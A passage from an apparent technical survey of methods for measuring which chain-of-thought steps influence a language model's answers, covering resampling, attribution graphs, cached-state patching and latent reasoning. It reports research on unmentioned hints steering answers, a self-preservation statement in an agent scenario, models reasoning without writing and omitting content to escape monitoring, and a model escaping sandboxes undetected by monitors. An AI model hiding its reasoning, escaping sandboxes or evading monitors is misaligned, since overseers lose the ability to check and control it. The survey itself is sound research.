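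Other methods can estimate the same scores with less compute, and choosing the question carefully can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. The study of job applications needed only one rollout per sentence because it measured the average effect of a kind of sentence. One rollout per sentence would not be enough to explain a particular decision. For a single trace, a practical compromise is to run a few rollouts at widely spaced points, then add more where the distribution of answers changes.

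### Steps that matter only together

Replacing one sentence at a time gives a misleading measure of each sentence's effect when several sentences do the same job. Suppose a solution mentions twice that leading zeros don't count, and the model is right 80% of the time if it has written at least one of these sentences but only 40% of the time if it has written neither. Removing one doesn't change accuracy, so each sentence scores zero, although removing both lowers accuracy by 40 points. If the model instead needs both of two steps, removing either one lowers accuracy by the full 40 points, and adding the two effects would count the same loss twice.

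The compute needed to test every pair of sentences grows quickly with the length of the trace. A trace of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, and testing them all with the same number of rollouts would take about 500 million tokens. The experimenter can test only likely pairs, such as sentences that state the same fact, or remove a whole group of related sentences at once.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) show in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that much of a trace can be unnecessary. They cut off correct mathematics solutions at the point where the model could already answer, then deleted steps one at a time as long as the remaining steps were plausible and still led to the right answer. When they used an estimate of each step's influence to choose the order of deletion, they could delete 69–82% of the steps on average across five models and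 two sets of problems.

Deleting steps in random order worked nearly as well, removing 67–78%. If a solution had only one sufficient set of steps, every order should end with that set, apart from sampling noise. The different totals suggest that many solutions contain several sufficient sets. Whether a step is removable can then depend on which steps were deleted before it, and a single importance score per step does not capture that dependence.

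These experiments made the model answer immediately after the deletions. A step that seems essential in that setup may matter little when the model can keep writing, because it can write the step again. Resampling gives a low score to any calculation that the model would soon redo, even if the answer depends on its result. The score measures how much difference it made to write the sentence at that point, not whether the argument needs it.

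### Internal causes that resampling leaves unchanged

Resampling cannot distinguish between two models that write the same text with the same probabilities but compute it differently. This matters for the result about self-preservation. An internal preference for survival could influence every rollout equally, with or without the sentence "My primary goal is survival", so removing the sentence would not reveal that influence. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are black-box and do not settle whether current models are motivated by self-preservation. Changing the scenario so that nobody threatens the agent, or changing the hidden states directly, would be a better test.

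Similarly, a sharp fork does not show that a model had no plan. The 2024 paper by Bigelow and colleagues suggests that forks at unexpected tokens may mean models decide what to say as they write. But in the couplet about the carrot, Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the line. A model that holds two candidate endings could also produce a sharp fork at the word that commits it to one of them.

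Hidden states can contain signs of a step's importance that are hard to see in the text. Nikankin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a step was removable, using only activations from that step and earlier ones. The classifiers were right at least 80% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the text, was right at most 60% of the time. The same information must be in the text, but in a less usable form. The experiment does not show that the model uses this information when generating the next steps.

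Resampling a sentence changes the cached keys and values as well as the text, so the measured effect combines the influence of both.

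## Estimating influence without full resampling

Resampling every sentence of a long trace takes a lot of compute. Other methods leave the recorded text in place and measure how later parts depend on earlier ones. This is much faster than generating new text, because a model can compute the probability of every token in a finished text in parallel. But because the model writes nothing new, these methods usually measure something closer to a direct effect than to the total effect of letting it continue.

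### Influence summed along paths

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz introduce CAGE, a method that traces an answer back to the prompt. Its graph connects sentences or tokens rather than the internal features used in circuit tracing. Any existing method for scoring direct influence can supply the edges. For example, one can blank out a sentence and measure how much the probability of each later sentence falls.

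CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the edges entering each generated sentence sum to one. It then adds influence over paths of every length, using the formula Ameisen and colleagues use to prune graphs of features. If row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds the edges into sentence $i$, the result is $Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$.

Suppose a prompt says that Ana buys three boxes of four pens and then gives away five pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 5 = 7", then "The answer is 7". The direct influences, with invented numbers, are:

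| Influence on | "Boxes" sentence | "Gives away" sentence | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (3 × 4 = 12) | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| Step 2 (12 − 5 = 7) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Step 3 (the answer) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Judged by direct influence on the answer, the "gives away" sentence matters three times as much as the "boxes" sentence. Adding the paths through steps 1 and 2 gives

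$$\text{boxes:}\quad 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.90 = 0.525$$

$$\text{gives away:}\quad 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.475$$

The credit is now almost even, which makes sense for a problem that needs both facts.

A path sum still doesn't measure the total effect. Step 1 has a direct influence of 0.10 on the answer and a path-summed influence of $0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.45$. But if an experimenter removed step 1 and let the model continue, the model would probably do the same multiplication later, and the total effect would be close to zero. The graph has no node for this repeated multiplication because the model didn't need to write it when step 1 was present.

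Summing over paths gives total effects in a linear causal model whose edges are true effects, positive or negative. CAGE's edges instead measure how much the probability of a fixed sentence depends on earlier text. The rescaling also always gives the prompt all the credit, even for a step that the model wrote only because of an unlikely random draw. When Walker and Ewetz left out the rescaling, the sums grew very large, and when they also allowed negative scores, influences cancelled out.

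Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with simply adding up direct influences, using five ways of scoring edges and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and counted how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. They report that CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. But even with the best combination, only 64% of the original sentences received such a share, although the distractors were very easy to recognise.

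### Credit that stops at the reasoning

A method that scores only direct influence gives most of the credit for an answer to the reasoning just before it. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of credit going to reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. When the model reasoned before answering, the share of key input tokens that the method ranked in the top tenth of the input fell from 26% to below 10%.

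Their method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of tokens at once. In an attention head, an earlier token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ depends only on token $j$. Its contribution to a span $S$ is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} \, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

so the software has to compute $v_j$ only once, however long the span is. If $Y$ is the sum of the span's output vectors and $Z$ is one contribution to it, the score is $\max(0, \lVert Y \rVert_1 - \lVert Y - Z \rVert_1)$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. This measures how much smaller $Y$ would be without $Z$.

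The first pass scores earlier tokens by their contribution to the answer. The next pass does the same for the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first, which moves their credit back to the tokens that influenced them. FlashTrace makes one such extra pass by default. With the numbers from the pens example, one extra pass gives 0.21 to the "boxes" sentence and 0.44 to the "gives away" sentence. These values are below the full sums of 0.525 and 0.475 because they omit the path through both steps, which a second extra pass would include.

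For a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. On tasks that required following a value from one variable to another through a long text, FlashTrace ranked 51–76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, and no other method exceeded 26%. But on the hardest retrieval task, it found under 8%. Pan and colleagues say the scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the span, not a direct causal effect.

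Several later methods build on this idea. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) sums over all paths in models that reason about images, arguing that a limited number of passes leaves too much credit in the reasoning. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the sign of each contribution, so it can also identify text that made the response less likely. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through conversation turns. In one set of agent conversations, this raised the share of true source turns it found from 18% to 87%.

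### Deleting each step once

AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimates how every step affects every later step. It divides the prompt and the trace into units, such as sentences, and models the average log probability per token of unit $t$ as

$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{j < t} \beta_{j,t} \, d_j$$

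where $d_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is present and 0 if the experimenter has deleted it. By default, the method deletes each unit once and runs the model over the remaining text. A single run gives the log probabilities of all later units, so the number of runs equals the number of units, not the number of pairs. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, this means processing about 600,000 tokens, or 2% of the number that resampling would generate.

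The causal model contributes little in this default version. With one deletion per unit and no penalty on the coefficients, the regression fits the data exactly, and each $\beta_{j,t}$ is the drop in log probability when unit $j$ is missing. More deletions would give the regression a larger role, but adding an equal number of two-unit deletions improved results on school mathematics by less than 1%. The equation also has no terms for combinations, so it can't represent two sentences that matter only together.

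Wei and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting up to a fifth of the earlier units, highest-ranked first, and measuring how far the log probability of the target unit fell. On school mathematics, AttriCoT scored 3–19% higher than the better version of the attention-blocking method that Bogdan and colleagues used. Asking a language model to rank the steps gave much worse results. The test favours AttriCoT, though, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to rank the units.

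AttriCoT estimates a controlled direct effect because it keeps the text between the deleted unit and the target fixed. When the target is the next sentence, there is no text in between, so the direct effect on its probability is also the total effect. The two effects can diverge as the distance between the unit and the target grows. This fits the earlier finding that attention blocking agreed better with resampling for sentences that were close together.

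### Decision points in one trace

Chang's (2026) *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* looks for the points in a trace that seem to set the direction of the model's reasoning. DRTC picks eight positions where the next token is uncertain or where the model's predictions shift between the five tokens before and the five after. At each position, it blocks attention to one 16-token chunk of earlier reasoning at a time, leaving the text unchanged.

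Let $s_k$ be the vector of log probabilities for every possible next token at decision point $k$, and $s_k^{(-i)}$ the same vector with chunk $i$ blocked. The score for the chunk is

$$\mathrm{DRTC}(i) = \sum_k u_k \, w_{k,i} \, \big\langle s_k - s_k^{(-i)},\; g \big\rangle$$

where $u_k$ weights the decision points, $w_{k,i}$ reduces the weight of unreliable effects, and $g$ is the direction from the first decision point's predictions to the last's. A positive score means that the chunk pushed the predictions towards where they ended up. The weakness is in $g$, which compares next-word predictions at two different places in the text. It may reflect which words happened to fit there more than any progress in the reasoning.

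In 355 of 500 mathematics problems, blocking the spans that DRTC associated with its decision points had a larger effect than blocking random spans. The random spans were matched for length but not for distance from the decision point, which could explain some of the difference. The rankings also depend heavily on the number of decision points. Using four instead of eight gave a ranking that correlated only 0.34 with the original.

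DRTC's correlation with other methods ranged from 0.53 for a gradient-based score to 0.04 for a version of activation patching. Some disagreement is reasonable because DRTC measures a narrow effect. As Chang notes, blocking attention at one position does not remove information that other positions have already taken from the chunk, and the decision point can still read their cached states. In the pens example, blocking the final step's attention to step 1 would miss any influence through step 2.

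### Forced answers and the commitment boundary

Other methods track the answer as it forms. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only traces where the model needed to reason and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

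The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes held a different answer with high confidence and then abandoned it. After the boundary, they often kept expressing doubt and rechecking their work, but confidence in the final answer stayed high.

To test the boundary, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems and forced the model to answer again. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and left out the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. Later steps therefore matter less, but they can still change the answer if they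 contain enough errors.

Scalena and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recognise the boundary from hidden states, so that software could stop the reasoning there. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the quickest setting used 39% fewer reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning. A more cautious setting used 26% fewer tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

A forced answer shows what the model can answer now, not what it would answer if it continued. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the latter with 50 rollouts from each step. They score a step by its advantage,

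$$A_t = E[r \mid \text{text through step } t] - E[r \mid \text{text before step } t]$$

where $r$ is 1 if the run ends in a chosen answer, such as the one in the original trace. This is a total effect, compared with whatever the model would otherwise have written. To get more from each rollout, they assumed that the success rate stays constant between a few jumps and pooled the rollouts from neighbouring steps.

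When a small Qwen3 model reasoned at length and got a wrong answer, the chance of that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases and in one sudden step in 24%. In 61% of all responses, correct and incorrect, rollouts favoured the right answer from the first step to the last. The models and problems differ from those of Scalena and colleagues, but rollouts and forced answers should give different results even on the same ones. In the pens example, rollouts from the start would almost certainly reach 7, while a forced answer might be wrong until the model had done the multiplication. The commitment boundary shows when the answer became available, which can be long after the outcome was effectively settled.

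### Decorative steps

The number-altering test in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* shows whether a step is necessary when the earlier steps are intact, and whether it is sufficient when their numbers are altered too. Let $\Delta_{\text{intact}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{altered}}$ be the resulting changes in the model's confidence in the original answer when it has to answer immediately. The True-Thinking Score is

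$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( |\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}| \big)$$

and a step counts as decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On a set of mathematics problems, this was true of nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those from the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most of these steps were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work.

Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of one model's accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This confirms that the model can read the answer from the remaining steps, but it does not show that the deleted steps were useless when the model wrote them. In the pens example, "3 × 4 = 12" is unnecessary once the text contains "12 − 5 = 7", but the model may have needed it to write that later step.

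A better test is to train a model on the shortened solutions and see whether it can still solve new problems. After this training, a 30-billion-parameter model used 488 tokens per mathematics problem instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. Many of the model's steps were therefore avoidable, though not necessarily the ones scored as decorative.

### Probes that predict importance

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains small classifiers, called probes, to predict resampling scores from hidden states. Researchers still need rollouts to produce the training labels, but the trained probes can then score new sentences without the hundreds of rollouts each prompt would otherwise require. The paper suggests that the scores reflect real properties of the model's computation, since hidden states predict them.

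A probe that predicts a step's importance may only be detecting properties of the text that accompany importance without affecting what the model does. Nikankin and colleagues found that probes using one model's hidden states could predict which steps were removable for another model. These probes seem to detect something about the problem and its solution that different models represent similarly. They need context, since their accuracy fell by 10–20 percentage points when the model saw each step without the text before it.

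Reading the text is a poor substitute for resampling. In an example from Du and colleagues, one self-check had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while another with similar wording raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to find the steps that mattered did better than a simple baseline but much worse than the best performance possible given the noise in the scores. Fine-tuning helped considerably for solutions with wrong answers, but much less for correct ones.

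### What the methods hold fixed

The methods answer different questions because they allow different things to respond:

| Method | What it changes | What it holds fixed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | Depends on how it scores edges, often one sentence | All other text | Direct influence, summed along paths |
| FlashTrace | Nothing | All text and hidden states | Information passed back through the reasoning |
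| AttriCoT | Deletes one unit | All other text | Direct effect on the probability of each later unit |
| DRTC | Attention from one position to one chunk | All text and all earlier hidden states | Direct effect on one next-token prediction |
| Forced answers | Cuts off the remaining reasoning | Text before the cut | The answer available at that point |
| Test for decorative steps | Numbers in one step | Earlier steps, intact or altered | Direct effect on an immediate answer |
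| Probes | Nothing | Everything | Whatever score supplied the labels |
| Rollouts | The step and everything after it | Text before the step | Total effect |

CAGE and FlashTrace have mainly been judged by deletion tests, which remove prompt text in order of its score and measure how quickly the probability of the recorded response falls. CAGE beat the simple sum of direct influences in all 120 comparisons, by 11–16% on average. On competition mathematics, FlashTrace beat the best alternative by under 2% on one version of the test and 9% on another.

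These results show that the methods find prompt text that the recorded response depends on. But the tests measure the probability of that exact response, which can fall because the model would phrase the same solution differently. The tests also remove only parts of the prompt, so they do not check whether the methods correctly estimate the influence of the model's own steps.

Comparing the estimated scores with resampling results would check them more directly. Chang leaves this to future work, and the main experiments on CAGE, FlashTrace and AttriCoT do not include it. An analyst could resample at the ten highest-ranked sentences of a trace and at ten others chosen at random. With 100 rollouts before and after each sentence, this takes 4,000 rollouts, compared with about 14,400 to resample a full trace of 144 sentences. The random sentences would show whether the estimated score had missed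 steps with large total effects, such as plans.

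## Separating the written text from the cached states

Resampling changes both the written text and the cached states, so it cannot show which one carried an influence. An experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. Because the text normally determines the cached states, the experimenter must build combinations that the model would not produce by itself.

### Words and states as a two-by-two design

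Suppose a model processes an earlier passage, such as a hint or a plan, then writes more text, then answers. The earlier passage has two versions, $e$ and $e'$. After $e$ the model writes the words $w$, and after $e'$ it writes $w'$. The states it stores for these later words also depend on the earlier passage. Crossing the two gives four cases:

| | Model has processed $e$ | Model has processed $e'$ |
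|---|---|---|
| Later words $w$ | Ordinary run | Same words, changed states |
| Later words $w'$ | Changed words, original passage | Ordinary run |

Let $Y(w,e)$ be the chance of a particular answer. Then

$$\text{effect of the words} = Y(w',e) - Y(w,e)$$

$$\text{effect of the states} = Y(w,e') - Y(w,e)$$

$$\text{total effect} = Y(w',e') - Y(w,e)$$

Suppose $e'$ contains a hint that the answer is B, and $e$ does not. In this invented example, the model answers B 20% of the time without the hint and 70% with it. When an experimenter copies the hinted reasoning into the prompt without the hint, the model answers B 50% of the time. When the prompt contains the hint but is followed by the unhinted reasoning, it answers B 30% of the time. The words account for 30 points of the 50-point increase and the states for 10, and the remaining 10 points appear only when both change. Starting from the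 hinted run, replacing the words lowers the rate by 40 points and replacing the states lowers it by 20. The text's share of the influence is therefore between 60% and 80%, depending on the starting point.

A single forward pass takes two inputs, the current token and the cache, and reads earlier words only from the cache. A more literal design that varied these inputs independently would therefore remove all the earlier text except the last token whenever it swapped the whole cache. Editing an earlier word while keeping every stored state would have no effect, so an experimenter always has to decide which states to recompute.

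### What to recompute

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. After a patch at layer $l$ and position $i$, the software has to recompute the layers above $l$ at that position and every later one, while feeding in the recorded tokens so that the text stays the same. If the experimenter instead keeps the original states at the positions between $i$ and the answer, the result shows only the effect that reaches the answer directly from position $i$.

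The experimenter edits a word and recomputes its keys and values, but keeps the old ones for the words after it. This tests whether the answer depends on the word itself or on information from it already stored at later positions. The replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, because in many models the stored keys depend on position.

Blocking only the answer's attention to a span has the limitation already described for DRTC, because the states at the positions in between still contain any information they received from the span. Removing that information requires blocking attention to the span from every later position and recomputing the states there. Even then, the text in between remains, and the model generated it with the span in its context.

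### The same words with different states

A method for saving memory provides a good test of what cached states add to the written text. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and summarise each one. In the training data, an average block has about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194. After each summary, the software deletes the block's keys and values, so later passes can attend only to the prompt, the summaries and the current block. But the model writes each summary while it can still attend to the block, so the summary's cached states may hold information from the block that its words do not.

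The researchers discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone, leaving the words of the summary unchanged. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. They ran each problem eight times with the recomputed cache, which gives a standard error of at most about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The drop may still overstate how much information the original states carried, because the model had trained only on summaries whose states were computed with the block still in context. Training a second model with recomputed states would allow a fairer comparison.

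In another experiment, the researchers inserted a random five-digit code into one block of a recorded solution and trained classifiers to read the code from the stored keys and values of a summary. The summary's text had nothing to do with the code. The classifiers recovered 60–70% of the digits from the states of that block's own summary, compared with 10% for guessing. They still recovered 26.7% from the next summary in the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% in a 32-billion-parameter one, even though the model processed that summary after the block was gone. The code must therefore have passed from the states of one summary to those of the next. Accuracy on a summary from before the block was exactly what guessing would give.

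No later step needed the code, so the classifiers show only that cached states can carry information that is not in the written text. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the model uses some of this information.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) patched hidden states while keeping the written text fixed. Their models solved problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" by writing out each step. The researchers inserted states from a run on a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time, and let the model generate only the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, patches over the written reasoning often changed the answer to that of the other problem, while patches over the problem statement rarely did. The answer depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the value needed.

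The answer therefore depended on the steps and was not already fixed when the model finished reading the question. But the experiment does not show that hidden states matter apart from the words at the same positions. In the lowest layers, a hidden state contains little information beyond the word itself, so patching there is almost the same as editing the text. A patch in a higher layer transfers more of what the model has computed from the context.

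### The same history with different words

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran the opposite test on agents that managed a small set of files. The agents had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, counting the pairs, out of 114, in which the agent moved the file:

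| | Reasoning written for the locked file | Reasoning written for the unlocked file |
|---|---|---|
| File is locked | 0 | 43 |
| File is unlocked | At most 2 | 45 |

The history remained in the prompt when the model recomputed its states for the swapped reasoning, so those states could have corrected the action, but they almost never did. Replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots kept the positions where the model could store states but removed the words. With dots, 47% of the model's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, about the same as with no reasoning, compared with 6% after its own reasoning. In this task, the reasoning influenced the model's actions mainly through its written content.

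The agent's reports about the files did not reliably predict its actions. When the researchers edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the agent's answer to a direct question about the lock shifted towards the false statement, but its action changed in just one pair. The action seems to depend on the plan reached in the reasoning rather than on the stated fact.

Patching gave a similar result for agents that acted without reasoning. To compare patches, Mouseli and Moayedi calculated the share of the difference between the two histories that each patch reproduced:

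$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

Here $x$ measures either the answer about the lock or the probability of moving the file. For the action, patching states in the history reproduced up to 57% of the difference in Qwen3-8B and up to 39% in Qwen3.5-9B. For the answer about the lock, most of the effect came from the tokens of the question. An agent's answer about what it believes may therefore depend on different states from the ones that drive its behaviour.

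The words did not dominate in every case. When the file's lock status had changed since the history first stated it, swapping the reasoning still reversed Qwen3-8B's actions but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's.

### How much of a hint acts through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used the two-by-two design to study hints that the written reasoning never mentions. Let $x$ be a multiple-choice question, $x_h$ the same question with a hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes after each. With $p_h$ as the probability of the hinted answer, they estimated

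$$\text{direct effect} = E\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

The indirect effect goes through the words alone, because the model recomputes the states of the copied reasoning without the hint. Macar and colleagues estimated something similar by copying longer and longer openings of a hinted trace into a prompt without the hint. The direct effect includes everything that does not depend on the words of the reasoning. When the model produces the answer, it can attend to the hint's states or to states in the reasoning that already carry information from the hint. Blocking attention from the answer to the hint would separate these two routes.

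For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was significant in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets in Llama 3 8B, but smaller on two in Gemma 3 4B. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint appeared in formatting code that gave away the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct options in the examples and the suggested option in the question. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written after a formatting-code hint made the hinted answer less likely.

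A significant indirect effect is less impressive if the reasoning ends by naming its answer, because copying "so the answer is B" into any prompt will make B more likely, however the model arrived at it. Cutting the reasoning off before its conclusion would show how much the earlier sentences contributed. Some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint probably did mention it, because the language model that checked for such mentions missed about two-thirds of them. Zaman and Srivastava's main point, that reasoning can transmit a hint's influence without ever mentioning the hint, still stands.

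### Moving states into a run without reasoning

Hidden states can also help when the experimenter moves them into a different run. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave two small models school mathematics problems twice, once with instructions to reason and once with instructions to give only the answer. They then replaced the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt with the state at one token of the reasoning, at the same layer. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half the layers.

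Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% of the problems correctly with reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those where the written reasoning had failed. In one such case, the model had to calculate how many grams of chips fit into a remaining calorie allowance. In its written reasoning, it multiplied 0.8 servings by the weight of the whole bag and got 240 grams. A patch from the word "each" there led to the correct answer, 48.

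The 99.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because each problem had nearly 3,000 chances to succeed, given around 180 tokens of reasoning and 16 layers. When the reasoning had failed, only about 13% of patches gave the right answer on average. The researchers also replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of these still worked. The problems in that test had about 650 successful patches each, so random vectors would probably also have solved many of the problems at least once. The other 79% stopped working, so most successful patches did depend on what the state contained.

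Most patches did not supply a finished answer. The patched model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out its full reasoning again, but only 10.8% when it gave just an answer. In the example about the chips, it did a new calculation. Such a patch often works by leading the model to write better reasoning, so part of its effect still passes through the text. Making the model answer immediately would isolate the information in the cached state itself.

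In a follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, sorted each question's reasoning states by whether patching them gave the right answer. They averaged each group and calculated a direction

$$d = c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

where $c^+$ is the mean of the successful states and $c^-$ the mean of the failed ones. Rotating the last state of the direct-answer prompt to point along $d$ raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B. These results are better than those of written reasoning, with about a tenth of the tokens. As a control, rotating towards the failed mean lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

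However, to sort the states for each question, the researchers needed the correct answer to that question. The direction may therefore partly encode the answer, especially on tasks with two options. An average direction for a whole task gave no improvement. The experiment shows that a single state can steer a model to the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model could have found that state without help.

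### Reasoning without any text

Latent-reasoning models feed back hidden states instead of tokens, so their reasoning steps contain no words to hold fixed. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* studied two such systems, Coconut and CODI, using six reasoning steps and base models from GPT-2 to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The researchers replaced one step's vector with zeros, recomputed the later steps, and counted how often the answer changed. On school mathematics, the answer changed in roughly 10–20% of cases or more for several of the models, and on common-sense questions mostly in under 10%. Some steps, often the middle ones, mattered more than others.

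To see how influence spread, they changed step $t$ and had the model predict the correct answer directly from a later step $s$. The strength of the influence is the average change in that prediction:

$$W_{t,s} = E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{step } t \text{ changed}}\big)\Big]$$

In models that wrote their reasoning in words, each step mainly influenced the next. In the vector-based models, many of the strongest influences skipped steps, and in Coconut they often ran from an early step directly to the last. Reading the steps in order would therefore explain such a model poorly, even with a perfect translation of each vector.

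The comparison with written reasoning is not quite equal, because the study represented a written step by the state at its last token, and changing that state left the step's other tokens in place. These models would also never produce a vector of zeros, and some answers may have changed for that reason alone. Replacing a step with the corresponding vector from another question would be less disruptive.

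### When the intervention changes the mechanism

Ordinary runs never pair text with mismatched cached states, so the positivity assumption fails for these combinations by design. A model may also treat the mismatch as an error and work around it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, using gpt-oss-20b and sums of two three-digit numbers. They changed one number in the model's step-by-step working, so that "511 + 30 =" became "611 + 30 =", and checked whether the model continued with 641 or the original 541.

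At this step, the edit apparently made the model direct its attention away from the altered number. The model followed the edited number only 21.1% of the time, which on its own would suggest that the written working hardly mattered. When the researchers froze the attention weights at values recorded from unedited runs on other sums, the model followed the edit 73.3% of the time. Freezing them at values from edited runs gave only 14.7%, so freezing alone does not explain the increase.

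The effect of patching also depended on the layer. Patching the number's hidden state in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the altered result, but patching earlier or later layers usually left the original one. A plausible explanation is that the early layers detect the inconsistency in time to change where later layers attend, while a patch in the last layers comes too late to be used.

The 21.1% figure measures what happens when this error appears in the text, while the 73.3% figure is a better estimate of how much an undisturbed run relies on the number. An experimenter who reported only the 21.1% would conclude that the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

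Several controls reduce these problems. One is to patch in a state that should change nothing, such as one from another run in which the same step had the same result. If the answer changes anyway, the patch itself is doing damage. Patching in random vectors of equal length shows how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size changes the answer. Mixing the real state with increasing amounts of noise should weaken the effect gradually, as it did for Mehrafarin and colleagues. States from before the source, like the earlier summary in the MEMENTO experiment, should contain no signal. It also helps to take the new states from a run in which the model itself wrote the alternative, and to run each edit both with attention free to change and with it frozen.

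As Kudo and colleagues acknowledge, a hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so a patch may transfer more than the experimenter intended. No control removes this objection entirely. A conclusion about whether an effect passes through the written text or the cached states is safer when the results of both patching the states and editing the words support it.

### What models now do without writing

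The division between words and states matters most to people who read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing. That checking depends on what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how far we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

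One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best among the tested models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The ability to reason without writing may keep growing as models become more capable, even if developers never aim for it.

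Monitors that see only an agent's actions are a weak substitute. In the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering such a monitor in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. (This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which it refused.)

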